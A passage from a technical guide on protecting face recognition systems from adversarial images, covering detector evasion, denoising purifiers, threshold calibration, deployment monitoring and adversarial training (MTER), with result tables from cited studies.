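where d is the detector's estimate that the photograph is attacked and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. If d falls below the detector's threshold, the photograph goes straight to the undefended embedder and the purifier never runs. The attacker can also accept being flagged and attack the purifier and embedder together. Whichever route is easier determines the security of the whole system, so adding a detector can weaken a purifier that would otherwise process every photograph.

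Undefended ArcFace is so easy to fool that an attacker can use most of the perturbation budget to deceive the detector. Deb and colleagues also found that smaller perturbations were harder to detect. Zhong and Deng (2019) warn in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* that detection is easy to break once the attacker knows the method.

Neither FaceGuard's main tests nor the challenge included such an attack. The closest result comes from a version of FaceGuard whose generator was trained to fool the detector. Detection accuracy on clean and AdvFaces images fell to 50%, the level of chance. This is only indirect evidence, because the detector was still learning while the generator trained against it, and the test attack did not target the detector. A proper test would run PGD on the formula above against the finished detector.

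Until a detector passes that test, an operator who expects informed attackers should denoise every photograph and use the detector only to raise alerts. If impersonation is the main worry, the operator could instead require both the original and the denoised photograph to match. An attacker then needs a single perturbation that works with and without denoising, but the system also rejects a genuine user if either version fails to match.

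### Installing the denoiser

The operator first has to decide whether to denoise the reference photographs as well as the new ones. Wang and colleagues use their purifiers only on new photographs, which leaves the stored embeddings unchanged. They mention that the method could also work at enrolment but do not study it. If people supply their own reference photographs, as passport applicants do, those photographs may also contain perturbations and need denoising.

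Denoising both photographs in a comparison usually changes the score more than denoising one. If a denoised embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, a genuine pair that scored 0.60 scores about 0.54 when the software denoises one photograph, and about 0.49 when it denoises both and the two errors are unrelated. If the denoiser instead gives all its outputs a common look, denoising both raises the scores, even between strangers. The developer should measure both arrangements on clean pairs before choosing. Keeping the original photographs is also worthwhile, because replacing the denoiser later means recomputing every denoised reference.

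The next step is to reset the threshold, because denoising shifts the scores. This takes far more impostor pairs than LFW provides. At a false match rate of 0.1%, its 3,000 impostor pairs would produce about three false matches, too few to set the threshold reliably. With 100,000 independent pairs there would be about 100. The pairs should include turned heads, poor light and any other conditions that occur in normal use.

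A threshold set on clean pairs may still leave the system open to attack. Wang and colleagues tested three thresholds for each purifier. At the first, the rate of false rejections of genuine users equalled the rate of false matches between clean photographs of different people. At the other two, it equalled the success rate of SGADV and FGSM impersonations, respectively. Each cell gives the share of genuine users rejected, then the share of SGADV impersonations accepted when attackers are unaware of the purifier.

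| Purifier | Set on clean pairs | Set on SGADV | Set on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 0.32% / 74.2% | 5.00% / 5.0% | 11.00% / 1.2% |
| Window mean filter | 0.74% / 45.8% | 6.36% / 6.2% | 9.94% / 3.8% |
| IWMF-Diff | 0.72% / 18.6% | 3.22% / 3.2% | 7.10% / 0.6% |

Most of DiffPure's protection comes from the stricter threshold, which also causes about sixteen times as many rejections of genuine users. An operator doesn't know which attacks to expect, so it makes more sense to decide how many false rejections are tolerable and compare purifiers at that level.

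Before the denoiser affects any decisions, the operator can run it alongside the existing system for a few weeks and record which decisions it would change. The operator can then examine each case in which a genuine user would newly be rejected. A cluster of these cases at one camera or in one group of people suggests that the denoiser was built on unsuitable photographs.

After turning on the denoiser, the operator should keep monitoring the rejection rate. The system cannot identify which rejected people were genuine, but someone who fails and then succeeds a minute later probably was. With 10,000 genuine attempts a day and a false rejection rate of 0.44%, we would expect about 44 false rejections, give or take 13, so a day with 70 would deserve attention. Rejected users also need a quick alternative, such as a second photograph or a member of staff. An operator who turns the denoiser off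 must also restore the old threshold.

### Adversarially training the embedder instead

A developer who controls the embedder could train it on adversarially altered face images and leave out the denoiser. This adds no time per photograph, but it requires training data and new reference embeddings. A developer can't retrain a commercial recogniser this way, but can put a denoiser in front of it.

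MTER, Zhong and Deng's method, fine-tunes an existing ArcFace model. For a photograph x of one person and a photograph t of another, it finds a perturbation δ that moves the embedding of x towards that of t. It then adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, m + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖²)

The penalty is zero only when the attacked photograph is closer, by at least the margin m, to its own clean version than to the other person. Fine-tuning usually took at most three passes through the training data.

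Zhong and Deng tested it with impersonation attacks that altered all 13,233 LFW photographs to match five chosen people, changing each pixel value by up to 10 steps. The table also gives accuracy on clean photographs from LFW and on YouTube Faces, a set of video clips.

| Training set | LFW, before and after | YouTube Faces, before and after | Impersonations accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
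| CASIA-WebFace | 99.5% / 99.5% | 95.6% / 94.8% | 100% / 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 99.7% / 99.6% | 97.7% / 97.5% | 100% / 35.6% |
| MS1M | 99.7% / 99.8% | 97.0% / 96.9% | 100% / 61.4% |

The loss of accuracy on clean images looks tiny, and the attacks targeted the fine-tuned embedder itself, but each ran for only about 12 iterations. Ren and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 2.62% for MTER on clean LFW images, higher than for any defence in the opening table, and adaptive PGD still defeated MTER almost completely.

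Other face recognition results also show adversarially trained networks doing worse on clean photographs. Deb and colleagues trained FaceNet on FGSM images, and its accuracy on clean LFW pairs fell from 99.13% to 98.27%, which roughly doubled the errors. In the 2025 challenge, SaeidUCC's adversarially trained network had an EER of 39.24% on clean photographs, compared with 4.11% for the winning blur system. The FGSM variants raised its EER by less than two points, but the network could hardly tell people apart to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. This one poor entry is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

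Yang and colleagues' 2020 benchmark was more favourable to adversarial training, which was the most robust defence they tested, although it lowered clean accuracy and took a lot of computation to train. They compared it with simple transformations, such as JPEG compression and coarser pixel values, rather than with trained denoisers. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on LFW, perturbation inactivation had lower error rates than MTER both on clean images and under adaptive PGD. A developer who can retrain the embedder still has reason to test both approaches, since neither MTER nor the challenge entry shows how well adversarial training would work on faces with the computing power that Xie and colleagues used on ImageNet.
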